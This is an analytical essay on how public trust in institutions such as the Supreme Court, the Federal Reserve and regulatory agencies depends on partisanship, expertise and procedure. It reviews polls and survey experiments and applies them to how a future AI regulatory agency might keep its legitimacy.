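The two polls differ on how far Republican approval has fallen, but both show it falling while Democratic approval stayed very low. Gallup records people without an opinion separately, but they made up only 7% of Republicans in July 2026, too few to explain the 16-point gap between the polls that month. In a comment quoted by Common Dreams, Gallup suggests that rulings against the administration may influence Republicans more than rulings in its favour.

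These poll results fit poorly with Gibson and Caldeira's account, in which winners credit the Court and losers largely forgive it. Here the losers' approval of the Court fell and the winners' approval barely rose. But approval measures specific support, so it is little evidence of whether Republicans would weaken the Court. The polls also can't distinguish Republicans who disliked the tariff ruling itself from those who resented a defeat for their president.

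Perceptions of the Court's record fit Bartels and Johnston's argument better. In Marquette's September poll, 75% of Democrats thought the Court had ruled for the Trump administration often or fairly often, but 54% of Republicans thought it had done so rarely or never. Most people in each party thus believed the Court tended to favour the other side.

The figures also show that a partisan gap can be misleading. In July 2025 the gap in Gallup's polling reached 64 points, which Bloomberg Law's *Partisan Gap in Public Views on Supreme Court Hits Record Level* (2025) compares with 61 points after Dobbs. A year later it had narrowed to 46 points, but only because Republicans had become more critical. An AI agency's partisan gap could likewise narrow because its supporters had become more critical.

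Ilya Shapiro, in City Journal's *Don’t Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls*, argues that confidence in all kinds of institutions has collapsed and that Americans still generally support the Court's rulings. A general loss of trust may well explain part of the long decline, but it does not easily explain why Republican approval fell by 17 points in a year when Democratic and independent approval hardly moved in the same poll.

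Recent evidence on diffuse support is thin. In September 2026 Marquette found majorities for limiting justices' terms (79%) and for adding justices to the Court (53%). The second figure is more worrying, because someone loyal to the Court could want term limits, but adding justices is a traditional way to overpower a court. Davis and Hitt think the Court probably still has enough support to fend off reform. One reason may be that its critics have other priorities. For *Diffuse Support, Partisanship, and the Electoral Relevance of the Supreme Court* (2024), Davis and Hitt asked 1,384 people in the week before the 2022 midterm elections to rank seven issues by importance to their vote. Most did not treat the Court as a top priority, even though Dobbs had been decided little more than four months earlier, and those who had lost faith in the Court cared about it least.

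### How much a decision has to matter to people

Publicity alone does not seem to cause lasting damage. Almost everyone knew about Bush v. Gore, and the Court kept its legitimacy. Dobbs was just as famous, but it also took away a right people had long thought they had, on a question of conscience, and it hurt a side that had already begun to lose regularly. These things happened together, so nobody can say which mattered most. In Gibson's July 2022 survey, moral conviction about abortion strongly affected how people's views on the issue shaped their support for the Court. By February 2023 that effect had almost vanished, although opinion on abortion had barely changed. Moral outrage may therefore explain the size of the initial shock better than its persistence, which would make repeated losing the more likely cause of the lasting damage.

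Most decisions by an AI agency would lack all of these features. If the agency delayed a model because testers had found that it could help someone attack a power grid, many voters would never hear about the delay. Johnston's results suggest that people do not divide over decisions they have not heard of, so the agency's obscurity would protect it for a while.

In the same results, the people who inferred the most from the health care ruling were those who knew little else about the Court. Nearly everyone would know that little about a new AI agency, so its first famous decision could settle their opinion of it, even if that decision was unlike all the others. Publishing a plain record of earlier decisions, including those that went the other way, might help journalists put the famous one in context, though few voters would read the record themselves.

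An agency has more control over what its decisions take away from people. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after less than a week on general release, so few people can have come to depend on it. Losing an assistant they had used for years, for work or for company, would be much more personal. An agency that cares about its legitimacy therefore has a strong reason to test models before release, when stopping one disappoints people but takes away nothing they already have.

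## The view that partisans judge an institution by who controls it

Bartels and Johnston's theory assumes that people have some idea of which way an institution's decisions lean, but many do not. According to a third view, people go by which party is in charge, which is easier to find out. They trust an institution while their own side runs it and distrust it when the other side takes over, regardless of what it has decided. If so, voters' reaction to an AI agency blocking a model would depend less on the test results than on who was president at the time.

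Central banks offer the best test of this view. Their decisions affect mortgages, jobs and prices, but few people follow how they make them, so voters have good reason to rely on a shortcut. Jerome Powell chaired the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) under both Donald Trump, a Republican who appointed him, and Joe Biden, a Democrat who reappointed him. InsuranceNewsNet's *Gallup: Americans lack confidence in major economic leaders*, a reprint of a 2023 Gallup report, reports that an average of 62% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats had confidence in Powell under Trump, between 2018 and 2020. Under Biden, the averages were 28% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats.

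In the meantime, inflation had reached 9% in the summer of 2022, which could have cost any central banker some support. But it does not explain why Democrats' confidence in Powell rose by 18 points.

### Two decades of trust in the Federal Reserve

Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, looked for the same pattern over a longer period. Their main source was Gallup's question about confidence in the Fed's chair, which nearly 23,000 people answered between 2001 and 2023. In every year, trust was highest among supporters of the president's party. With age, sex, education and income held constant, these supporters were 24 percentage points more likely than independents to have a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the chair, while supporters of the opposition party were 4 points more likely. The 20-point difference between the parties was nearly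 twice the 11-point effect of having a college degree.

Binder and her colleagues estimate that the difference has also grown, from about 16 points in 2001 to 2008 to 20 points in 2009 to 2019 and 31 points after that. Trust in the federal government as a whole has become more partisan too. Before 2000, it depended much less on who held the White House, according to the Marquette Law School Poll. During Biden's presidency, 31% of Democrats trusted the government all or most of the time, compared with 12% of Republicans. A new agency therefore has to win trust from a more divided public than the Fed faced in 2001.

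Few partisans seem to trust their own side's central bank because they expect it to set interest rates they like, though that might be a sensible reason. In January 2025, Binder and colleagues asked people how Trump's election would affect inflation, and why. Only 3% of those who expected inflation to rise and 5% of those who expected it to fall mentioned monetary policy, although they had just been asked several questions about the Fed. About a third of those who expected inflation to fall named Trump but no policy area, including one who wrote, "President Trump knows what he is doing".

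### Whose side people think the Fed is on

The president's party is only a rough guide to who people think controls the Fed, so Kuang, Weber and Xie (2024) asked people directly. In *Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve*, they surveyed 5,205 Americans and found that most Republican-leaning people thought the Fed favoured Democrats, while most Democratic-leaning people thought it favoured Republicans. These majorities are presumably of those who saw any bias, because the same economists later reported that only 15% of all respondents had thought the Fed leaned Republican.

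They repeated the exercise on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, with more than 5,600 people. In Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025), *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, 12% of respondents believed the Fed favoured their own party, 31% believed it favoured the other party and 57% believed it was neutral. Those who thought it favoured the other party trusted it less to manage inflation and unemployment and to care about ordinary Americans. They also rated it as less independent on all five aspects the survey covered, including its legal protection, its budget and whether it chose leaders for their expertise.

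Democrats and Republicans as groups hardly differed in how independent they thought the Fed was. Views varied more with whose side people thought it was on. The survey cannot show which belief came first, and some people may have disliked the Fed for other reasons and then concluded that it must be on their opponents' side. More than half the public did not think the Fed was on either party's side, which is also a problem for the view in its simplest form.

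One result complicates the idea that partisans are loyal to an institution their party controls. People who saw the Fed as their own party's institution generally trusted it more, but the Republicans among them rated its freedom to set policy and its financial independence lower. Kuang and colleagues suggest that these Republicans expected Trump to pull the Fed towards his policies and did not mind. That expectation may be why they trusted the Fed.

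### Support for independence before and after an election

Trust in a central bank is mostly specific support. Support for its independence is closer to diffuse support, because it concerns who ought to decide. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, surveyed about 1,500 Americans on the Fed's independence in August 2024, two weeks after Biden left the presidential race. Nearly half wanted to leave it as it was, about 30% wanted less of it and under 20% wanted more, with little difference between the parties.

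Some respondents then read that if the Fed lost independence, the president would probably gain power over interest rates. This raised their support for independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Many people had apparently wanted to weaken the Fed without considering who would take over its powers.

Other groups read the same text with an added passage that presented either Trump or Kamala Harris as likely to win. Compared with people who had read nothing about the president's power, support for independence was 0.44 standard deviations higher among partisans who read that an opponent was likely to win, and 0.15 higher among those who read that their own candidate was. DiGiuseppe and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Their planned comparison was with people who read only about the president's power. Relative to that group, reading that their own candidate was likely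 to win lowered partisans' support by 0.13 standard deviations, while reading that an opponent was likely to win had no clear effect. Most of the difference came from Democrats.

After the election, the researchers questioned 1,022 of the participants again. Democrats had become more supportive of the Fed's independence and Republicans less so. Other events in those three months could have contributed, but it is hard to think of one that would have moved the parties in opposite directions.

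When people's own party wins the presidency, they tend to trust institutions more but see less need to protect them from the president. So if an agency is popular with the governing party, few of its admirers may be willing to defend its independence.

### Power over the president and power over the public

Brandon Bartels has found much the same split in opinion about courts. In *Election Outcomes, Dobbs, and Public Support for Judicial Power*, he and fellow political scientist Eric Kramon distinguish a court's power over the president from its power over the people. They expected a president's supporters to resent the first, because it constrains their own leader, but to welcome the second, because presidents appoint justices and supporters assume the Court will come to share their views.

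Bartels and Kramon used 16 national surveys from February 2020 to March 2023, spanning the change from Trump to Biden. In the first survey, about 90% of Democrats but only 60% of Republicans agreed that the Supreme Court should be able to make rulings the president must follow. By mid-2021, with Biden in office, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats. They estimate that having one's own party in the White House made people 7 percentage points less likely to support the Court's power over the president, and 5 points more likely to support its power over the public.

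These effects are modest, and the Dobbs abortion ruling soon had a larger one. On this view, Democrats should be more willing than Republicans to let the Court bind the public when a Democrat is president, and before Dobbs they were. After the ruling, Democrats' support for that power fell by 12 points, while Republicans' support rose by 13. Bartels and Kramon conclude that control of the presidency sets a baseline, which a famous decision can overturn. People therefore still care about the results of decisions, at least when the stakes are as high as they were in Dobbs.

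Bartels and Kramon developed their theory from research on African courts, so the pattern is not unique to the United States. It may be weaker for central banks in countries where no single politician is so closely identified with the bank. DiGiuseppe and his colleagues do mention political attacks elsewhere, by British Conservative MPs who demanded a review of the Bank of England's independence and Australian Greens who tried to limit the Reserve Bank's. But the European research they summarise, much of it on the European Central Bank, mainly links trust to financial knowledge and to general trust in institutions. British or German voters may therefore not change their minds about a central bank whenever the government changes.

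### How leaders' attacks work

A party cue lets people judge an institution by whether a leader they trust likes it, rather than by how well it does its job, which is harder to assess. Someone who knows nothing about interest rates can still learn from a president's insults that the Fed's chair is on the other side. The cue's effect depends on who gives it. In Nelson and Gibson's 2019 experiment, criticism from Trump damaged the Supreme Court's standing only among people who had confidence in him.

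The effect is harder to find outside experiments. Binder and her colleagues found no sign in either of two long-running surveys that Republican trust in the Fed fell after Trump began attacking Powell on Twitter in 2019. Republicans may not have noticed the tweets, or may have found it hard to regard Trump's own appointee as an enemy.

Trump's second-term campaign against Powell was longer and harsher. In January 2026, 65% of Republicans wanted the Fed to lower interest rates, as Trump was demanding, compared with 35% of Democrats (YouGov, 2026). In the August 2024 survey by DiGiuseppe and his colleagues, the parties had hardly differed over whether lower rates would benefit them personally. The two questions are different, but the 2024 result suggests that people's finances cannot easily explain the 30-point gap, which looks more like a response to Trump's position.

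The attacks did not turn the country as a whole against Powell. In a Gallup poll from December 2025, he had the highest approval of any national political figure, at 44% (Washington Examiner, *Poll finds every major political figure underwater in approval*, 2025). Only 34% of Republicans approved of him, according to The Daily Beast, after months of Trump calling him "stupid" and worse. In YouGov's January poll, Americans trusted Powell more than Trump to set interest rates. They were split over the Justice Department's criminal investigation of him, with 32% in favour and 38% against.

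Partisans can also excuse their own leaders for pressuring agencies. UMass Poll's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (August 2026) found that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on what counts as corruption. But they judged a president's use of federal agencies to investigate political opponents less harshly when the president was from their own party. Public agreement that agencies should be impartial may thus give an agency little protection when the president wants it to take sides.

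### The break in 2025

On this view, Republicans should have come to trust the Fed more than Democrats did when Trump returned to office. In the 2024 survey by Kuang and colleagues, Republican-leaning respondents said they would trust the Fed more if Trump won, and Democratic-leaning respondents said they would trust it less.

Democrats still trusted the Federal Reserve more than Republicans did after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, contrary to what this view would predict. Binder, Couture and Smit surveyed 3,145 people in two waves, five days before the inauguration and five days after it. On a scale from 0 to 10, Democrats' average trust in the Fed's ability to stabilise inflation rose from 4.7 to 5.0, while Republicans' rose from 4.1 to 4.3. Five days is not long for people to change their minds, but Democrats still viewed the Fed more favourably that August. In Pew Research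 Center's *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (2025), 60% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans viewed it favourably. The Republican figure had risen by only 6 points in a year, and the Democratic one had hardly changed.

Yet partisans had changed their minds about other parts of the government, as the same poll shows.

| Favourable view (%) | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
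|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 33 | 51 | 55 | 28 |
| Homeland Security | 41 | 68 | 57 | 26 |
| Federal Reserve | 35 | 41 | about 60 | 60 |

Binder and her colleagues suggest two reasons why the Fed was different. Republicans may not have forgiven it for the inflation that began in 2021. In the January survey they rated its handling of inflation at 3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.6 among Democrats. The pandemic may also have left many Republicans suspicious of experts in general, whoever is president, which would affect health agencies too. If either explanation is right, people judge an institution by what it has done or what kind of institution it is, as well as by who controls it.

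Neither reason explains the Democrats' views very well. Their rating of the Justice Department fell by half under Trump, but their rating of the Fed stayed the same. The most likely explanation is that they did not think Trump controlled the Fed. Trump wanted to get rid of its chair, Powell, and his insults showed Democrats that Powell was not his ally. Republicans could see this too, which may be why their trust in the Fed recovered so little.

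Trump's election did affect people's views on matters they thought he controlled. In Binder and her colleagues' survey, Republicans expected prices to fall slightly over the next year, while Democrats expected inflation of 6%, even though Democrats trusted the Fed more than Republicans did.

Perceived control can therefore explain much of the break, but a theory that relies on it becomes harder to disprove. The reasoning is circular if we decide whether an institution counts as the president's by checking whether trust in it follows him. To avoid this, pollsters would need to ask who controls an institution before they measure whether trust has changed. Kuang and her colleagues came close by asking about the Fed's partisan leaning. On inauguration day, 25% of respondents thought it leaned Republican, up from 15% in April 2024, which suggests that some people, though far from most, had started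 to see it as Trump's.

### A Fed chair of the president's choosing

A better test came in May 2026, when the Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to replace Powell, on a party-line vote (Roytburg, 2026, *Kevin Warsh confirmed as Fed chair in party-line vote*). No Fed chair had been confirmed that way before. Senators had approved Powell by 84 votes to 13 in 2018 and by 80 to 19 in 2022, according to The Daily Signal's *Warsh Becomes Fed Chair Amid Historic Partisanship*. Even Ben Bernanke's confirmation in 2010, then the narrowest ever for a Fed chair, passed by 70 to 30.

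Politicians' cues about Warsh were as partisan as the vote on his confirmation. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, called him a "sock puppet". Her colleague Mark Warner was more restrained but also tied his opposition to Trump's efforts to make the Fed serve a political agenda (Warner, *Warner Statement on Voting Against Warsh’s Confirmation as Fed Chair*, 2026). Trump held the swearing-in at the White House. Reuters' *Trump and Warsh’s fates are now tied, for better or worse* observed that Trump could no longer blame the Fed's results on someone else's choice of chair.

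If people judge the Fed by who controls it, Republican trust should rise under Warsh and Democratic trust should fall, perhaps as sharply as opinion of the Justice Department changed. If Republicans distrusted the Fed because they resented inflation or disliked experts, their trust should stay low. A change would be easiest to interpret if it came before Warsh had done much. Once he cuts interest rates, Republicans might trust him more simply because they wanted lower rates.

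Controlling an institution does not guarantee that a party's supporters will keep approving of it. In surveys by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, the share of Republicans who thought the federal government was operating worse than a year earlier rose from 17% in April 2025 to 28% in April 2026, although their party was in charge throughout.

### Whether explaining the institution helps

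If people are suspicious of an institution because they think it sides with the other party, correcting that belief might reduce their suspicion. Kuang and her colleagues tested this in their inauguration-day survey. One group read about the Fed's structure: its governors serve 14-year terms that span several presidencies, and the committee that sets interest rates includes both Republicans and Democrats. A second group read about the Fed's goals of high employment and stable prices, a third read about how it had brought inflation down, and a fourth read none of these texts.

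A week later, the researchers questioned about 70% of the participants again. All three texts had made people more likely to see the Fed as neutral, and the one about its structure had the largest effect. The texts on structure and goals also increased trust in the Fed's concern for all Americans. None of the three clearly increased trust in its ability to manage the economy, and only the text about goals made people see the Fed as more independent.

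Binder and her colleagues had less success when they tried to reassure people with evidence of support from both parties. They told one group that the president nominates the Fed's governors and the Senate approves them, and that Trump had appointed Powell and Biden had reappointed him. This had no effect on trust, and it made respondents, mainly Democrats, think the Fed less independent. Another group read that Senate votes on nominees had become more partisan, which reduced both trust and perceived independence. News that Trump might try to replace Powell made no measurable difference.

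The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Binder and her colleagues asked about trust in the Fed's ability to stabilise inflation, and Kuang and her colleagues found no clear effect on trust in its ability either. The wording probably mattered too. The more successful text described long terms and a mixed committee without naming any politician, while the other mentioned Trump, which may have drawn some Democrats' attention away from the rest of the text.

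This suggests that an AI agency introducing itself to the public would do better to explain that its experts come from both parties and serve terms that outlast a presidency, if both are true, than to list the presidents who have supported it. The gains would probably be small, and they would be easier to achieve before a party leader had told millions of people that the agency favored one side.

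The US government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, whose head serves the president. If people come to know the centre at all, they are more likely to see it as they see the Justice Department than as they saw Powell's Fed. Its standing with each party would then change with every new president, even if its staff and tests stayed the same. Neither party would be the permanent loser that Gibson worries about, but both would have little time to build a loyalty to the centre that could survive the next election.

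## The view that independence, expertise and fair procedure earn acceptance

If voters distrust an agency because they think the other party runs it, one remedy is to remove it from party control by appointing experts, protecting them from the president and requiring them to hear all sides before they decide. People who lose a case might then accept the result because they respect how the agency reached it, even if they feel no loyalty to the agency. However, most experiments on this idea have involved people with little at stake.

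The idea that fair procedure earns acceptance owes most to Tom Tyler, a social psychologist who has studied why people accept the decisions of authorities such as the police. According to Feinstein's *Legitimizing Agencies* (2024), the main finding of this research is that people who experience a procedure as fair are more willing to see the authority as legitimate, and so to accept its decisions. Fairness here mainly means a chance to be heard, a neutral decision-maker and respectful treatment.

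Fair procedure may matter most to people who dislike a decision. According to Seyd, Cichocka and Panayiotou (2022), in *Decision responsiveness and the legitimacy of public agencies*, earlier studies suggested that people pay little attention to how an authority reached a decision unless they dislike the outcome. But some studies also found a "frustration effect", in which people are angrier when an authority consults and then ignores them than if it had never consulted them. Feinstein also cites a European study of decisions by local school administrators in which getting the preferred outcome mattered more than fair procedure.

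Much of this research concerns people who have dealt with an authority themselves. Few voters would testify before an AI agency, so most would only hear that it had listened to other people.

### Feinstein's experiments on American agencies

Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, tested how people judge procedures they have only read about. His online experiments in 2022 and 2023 included 9,078 Americans, half of whom had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and half for Joe Biden. Each person read a short account of one decision, in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau banned most loans with annual interest above 36%, the Department of Transportation limited truckers to ten hours' work a day, or the EPA let power plants release 10% more pollution to make energy cheaper. The account also said whether Trump or Biden was president at the time.

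Some people read only about the decision. Others also read one of these descriptions of how the agency had made it:

- **Insulated experts.** The law made the agency hire staff for their training, not their political views, and protected them from punishment for disagreeing with political leaders. These staff wrote the policy and a technical report explaining it.
- **Public participation.** The agency invited comments from the public, spent months considering them and gave its reasons where it disagreed.
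- **Presidential involvement.** The president chose the agency's head, could fire that person at any time and called for the policy in a speech. White House aides then approved it.

Feinstein gave another group a neutral text of similar length about how agencies issue regulations, because a longer text might make an agency seem more thorough whatever it said. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the decision was "legitimate", a word Feinstein did not define for them. The table shows how much each description changed the average rating compared with the neutral text. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

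| Description | CFPB (loans) | Transportation (truckers) | EPA (pollution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated experts | +0.22* | +0.19* | +0.23* |
| Public participation | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Presidential involvement | −0.27* | −0.04 | +0.16 |

Telling people that insulated experts had written the policy raised legitimacy for all three agencies, but only by a ninth to a seventh of a standard deviation. The true effect may be larger, because many people in the other groups probably assumed that experts had written it. In a separate check, Feinstein found that the text about experts raised people's belief that the agency had used expertise by only about 0.3 points, while the text about participation raised their belief that the public had been able to take part by more than 3 points.

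The description combined independence with expertise, so the results cannot show whether people cared that the staff were safe from dismissal or that the staff knew their subject. An AI agency could easily have one without the other, for example by employing excellent engineers who answer to a cabinet secretary.

These results provide little evidence that voters share the view, argued by several Supreme Court justices, that presidential control gives agencies their legitimacy. Trump voters did rate the trucking and pollution decisions about 0.6 points higher after reading that Trump had influenced them, and they rated the trucking decision 0.4 points lower when Biden had. Biden voters rated the loan decision lower when Trump was involved, but they did not see any of the decisions as more legitimate when Biden was involved.

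The text about experts did better across party lines. In some scenarios it raised legitimacy among both the president's voters and his opponents, and it did not lower legitimacy in any group. Feinstein suggests that even people with strong views may prefer a moderate civil service to policy that swings between sides after each election.

He does not report the effects separately for people who disliked the decision, but most participants probably disliked the one in the pollution scenario, since 80% of Americans in a 2020 poll he cites wanted tougher limits on power plants' carbon emissions. Those who read the neutral text rated that decision's legitimacy at 3.42, about two points lower than the other agencies' decisions, and the rating was low in both parties. The text about experts raised the rating as much as it did in the other scenarios, which suggests that it can influence people who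 dislike a decision. But the average rose only to 3.65, still below the midpoint of the scale. The content of the decision seems to have mattered roughly ten times as much as who wrote it, although people's opinions of the three agencies may explain some of that difference.

Feinstein also measured support for the policies. Reading about the experts made people somewhat readier to call a policy legitimate but had no detectable effect on their support for it, as Tyler's research would predict. For most people, though, the two judgments were close. Their correlation was 0.83, and legitimacy ratings averaged only about a third of a point higher than support ratings.

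### How much people value public participation

Feinstein's weak results for participation may be due to the form he tested, "notice and comment". In this standard American procedure, an agency publishes a proposal and anyone may respond, but very few people do. Feinstein and Walters compared it with more ambitious methods in *Valuing Administrative Democracy* (2026). They told 4,050 people, split evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris voters, that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering whether to raise airline pilots' retirement age from 65 to 75. One group read that the agency would simply write and publish the new rule. The others read that it would first involve the public in some way. Participants then answered eight questions about matters such as the agency's fairness, accountability and trustworthiness, and Feinstein and Walters averaged the answers into a score from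 1 to 7.

The agency that consulted nobody scored 4.42. Notice and comment raised the score to 4.57, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. The score was 4.88 if the agency also sought out groups that might not respond and waited until it had heard a balanced range of views. The highest score, 5.05, was for a method in which airline executives, union leaders, safety advocates and passengers tried to agree on a proposal with a mediator's help, and the public could then comment. This method raised the score by half a standard deviation overall, with gains of 0.75 points among Harris voters and 0.50 among Trump voters.

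These effects are several times larger than the effect of Feinstein's insulated experts. This may be partly because an agency that consults nobody looks unusually high-handed, which makes any alternative seem better. More importantly, participants judged the procedure before the agency had decided anything, so none of them had lost, and they were not told which party was in charge. The results therefore suggest that voters in both parties could agree on a procedure in advance, but not that they would still respect it after it produced a result they hated.

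Participation takes time, so Feinstein and Walters ran a second experiment in which people chose between pairs of procedures that differed in method and length. People still preferred the more ambitious methods when these took years longer, though their patience had limits. An AI agency with a few weeks to test a model would have little time for such methods. It could use them when writing its general standards, before anyone knew which company's model would fail. But giving AI executives a role in the process would also make it easier to accuse the agency of serving the industry.

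The other experiments that Feinstein and Walters review, most of them European, give mixed evidence about people who don't get the decision they wanted. In some, the benefit of participation depended on what the authority decided, while in others it persisted after an unfavourable outcome. In several, legitimacy fell when a government asked a panel of citizens for recommendations and then departed from them. In an American experiment on food and drug rules, Alexander Ruder and Neal Woods found little evidence that fair procedure makes a rule legitimate in all circumstances, but people could think less of an agency that chose to skip it. An agency may therefore get little credit for consulting people and still be judged worse if it doesn't.

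### A European agency with a bad name

Glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller that some people fear causes cancer, is a more contentious issue than pilots' retirement. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the European Union scientific advice on risks in food, has assessed that danger. In *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, Rimkutė and Mazepus (2025) showed an account of this work to 1,476 Dutch people in June 2022, most of whom knew little about EFSA.

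Some participants also read that EFSA had relied on scientific experts, high-quality data and rigorous methods. Separately, some read that EFSA had a record of performing well, following the law and behaving ethically, while others read that its record was bad. Rimkutė and Mazepus then asked participants whether EFSA had made its evaluation in a reasonable way, whether they would accept its recommendation to use glyphosate in the Netherlands and whether they could trust EFSA. The table gives the average of the three answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

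| EFSA's record | Nothing about expertise | Text about expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.28 | 4.74 |
| Not mentioned | 4.03 | 4.74 |
| Bad | 2.74 | 3.72 |

Overall, the text about expertise raised legitimacy by almost half a standard deviation. It also seems to have worked on people who disliked the recommendation. Before the experiment, 37% of participants said they opposed using glyphosate, and the effect of expertise did not differ significantly between them and the rest. This is the most direct evidence that expertise can raise legitimacy among people who dislike a decision, although Rimkutė and Mazepus do not report whether it worked equally well on supporters of different parties.

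A bad record lowered legitimacy by 0.8 standard deviations compared with saying nothing about EFSA's record, which was more than expertise raised it. Expertise offset some of the loss, but an expert agency with a bad record still scored lower than an agency about which people had read nothing good or bad. A good record hardly helped. This counts somewhat against Gibson and Caldeira's idea that institutions build up goodwill by performing well, though reading one paragraph in a survey is very different from decades of experience with an institution.

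The text also stated EFSA's failings as facts. A party leader's attack, by contrast, may persuade only people who trust that leader, as in Nelson and Gibson's experiment on the Supreme Court.

### When politicians contest the agency's advice

*Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* (Mazepus and Rimkutė, 2026) reports a later experiment by the same researchers. They asked 1,519 people in Slovakia and Finland to read about EFSA's advice on the right temperature, humidity and airflow for storing aged meat safely. In every version, the national parliament objected and wanted the advice changed. EFSA agreed in half the versions and refused in the other half.

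EFSA's defence of its advice also varied between participants. Some read about studies showing that harmful moulds and bacteria can grow on badly stored meat. Others read that the World Health Organization and food safety agencies in Japan, New Zealand and Canada had endorsed the advice, and the rest read neither.

Parliament's complaint itself seems to have reduced EFSA's perceived legitimacy. A comparison group that read nothing about the complaint rated EFSA's legitimacy at 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.20 among people who read that EFSA had rejected it. Mazepus and Rimkutė had not planned this comparison in advance, but a loss of 0.4 points is notable for a dispute only about how restaurants should store meat.

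Participants rated EFSA as less independent when it gave in than when it refused, but on average they considered it no less legitimate. Mazepus and Rimkutė suggest that some people may have seen the refusal as integrity and others as defiance of their elected representatives. If so, the two reactions could have cancelled out.

EFSA's defences achieved little either. Citing the studies had no significant effect. The foreign endorsements raised legitimacy by 0.2 points, but the effect was not significant after controlling for differences between the two countries. Participants' ratings rose slightly after they all read a message in which EFSA expressed concern for consumers and their families, but there was no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice.

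Expertise had helped EFSA in the Netherlands, but it did not help here. The original advice was already detailed and scientific, so it may have convinced people of EFSA's competence before they read any more. Alternatively, once politicians dispute a scientific finding, people may hear further science as one side's argument. The second explanation would be much worse for an AI agency, because its test results would become less persuasive just when it needs them most.

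This experiment comes closest to an AI agency's likely situation, but in it a whole national parliament objected to advice from a European body, so the conflict was between a country and an outside institution. In a dispute between two parties, one party's leaders might well defend the agency. The average effect of standing firm could then be close to zero even if it pleased half the voters and angered the other half. Mazepus and Rimkutė do not break their results down by party, so their results don't show whether this happened in Slovakia or Finland.

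### A British council and a phone mast

Officials who make an unpopular decision often say that it is in the public's long-term interest. Seyd and colleagues tested whether this works in an experiment with 401 British people in 2015. Participants read a newspaper-style story about a local council deciding whether to allow a new mobile phone mast, which most residents opposed. Versions of the story differed in whether the council held public meetings, followed the majority's wishes, or consulted independent scientists so that its decision would reflect residents' best interests. When the council consulted the scientists, it always followed their recommendation.

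Seyd and colleagues also asked participants for their own views on phone masts. When the council overruled the majority, following scientific advice made its decision seem more legitimate, but only to participants who already agreed with it.

Consultation, by contrast, raised legitimacy among people who disliked the decision and made little difference to those who liked it, as the earlier research on losers would predict. A council that consulted residents and then overruled them seemed no less legitimate than one that overruled them without asking, so there was no frustration effect.

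On this evidence, an AI agency that had just blocked a popular model would gain more from showing that it had listened to the model's users than from telling them that scientists knew what was good for them. But the evidence is fairly thin. The participants were young and well educated, and 84% of them supported phone masts, so most of the "losers" had read about a council rejecting a mast in a town where they did not live. The message about residents' interests was also weak. In a separate check, it raised people's ratings of whether the council had considered those interests by only about one point on a ten-point scale. Seyd and colleagues did not compare supporters of different parties.

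Their result also conflicts with the Dutch one, where expertise worked about as well on glyphosate's opponents as on everyone else. One reason may be that EFSA was answering a largely factual question about cancer, and people can dislike an answer while respecting the work behind it. The British scientists were advising on what was best for residents, and someone who wanted a better phone signal could reasonably feel that this was not a question for scientists. An AI agency would face both largely factual questions, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and questions of value, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for the model's benefits.

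### From one vignette to years of attack

In all these experiments, people read a short text and answered questions about it straight away. They had no reason to doubt what it said about the agency's procedures, and Feinstein excluded anyone who had not read it carefully. In ordinary life, most voters know almost nothing about how an agency works, and many would first hear about its procedures from someone attacking or defending them. A party leader who wanted to discredit an AI agency would probably deny that its experts were independent.

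None of the experiments followed people over time. An effect of a fifth of a point might fade within days, or it might grow if people kept hearing about the agency's fairness. The effect of attacks might also fade or grow, and the Dutch results suggest that a bad reputation has a larger effect than a good one. If so, an agency that received equal amounts of praise and criticism would lose acceptance.

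The issues were also mild. Feinstein points out that payday loans and truckers' hours are not "culture war" subjects, and he cites a study of the US Congress in which fair procedure mattered less when an issue was highly charged. The questions also mostly concerned a single decision. Participants who called a decision legitimate might still want to abolish the agency after three more like it, but nobody asked them about that.

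The Federal Reserve has had expert staff and long fixed terms for decades, yet trust in it became more partisan. Independence and expertise may have limited the damage, since Democrats kept their good opinion of the Fed after Trump returned to office. But if they did so because they saw Powell resist him, an AI agency might have to stand up to leaders of each party before voters in both believed it was independent.

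## The view that an agency should answer to elected leaders

Some people believe that authority over AI belongs to voters, who delegate it to a president or minister, and that officials share it only while they answer to that leader. They most want to avoid an AI agency that wins trust by standing up to presidents. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask how an agency can keep the public's loyalty in a fight with elected leaders, because the agency should not be able to win that fight.

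### Correcting an agency that is wrong

Suppose an AI commission is too cautious. It blocks a model that many doctors want, but gives careful reasons and keeps the trust of most of the public. A new president then wins an election after promising to reverse its policy. If the law protects the commissioners from dismissal, the president has to wait for their terms to end. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has five members on staggered seven-year terms. If the AI commission had the same terms, a seat would open about every seventeen months, and replacing a majority could take three or four years if nobody left early. AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

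A commission that was too lax would be just as hard to correct. If it had a reservoir of goodwill like the one Gibson describes, it could get away with its mistakes for years.

Expertise doesn't solve this problem, because how much risk to accept in return for better medicine is a question of values, and a chemist's answer to it counts for no more than anyone else's.

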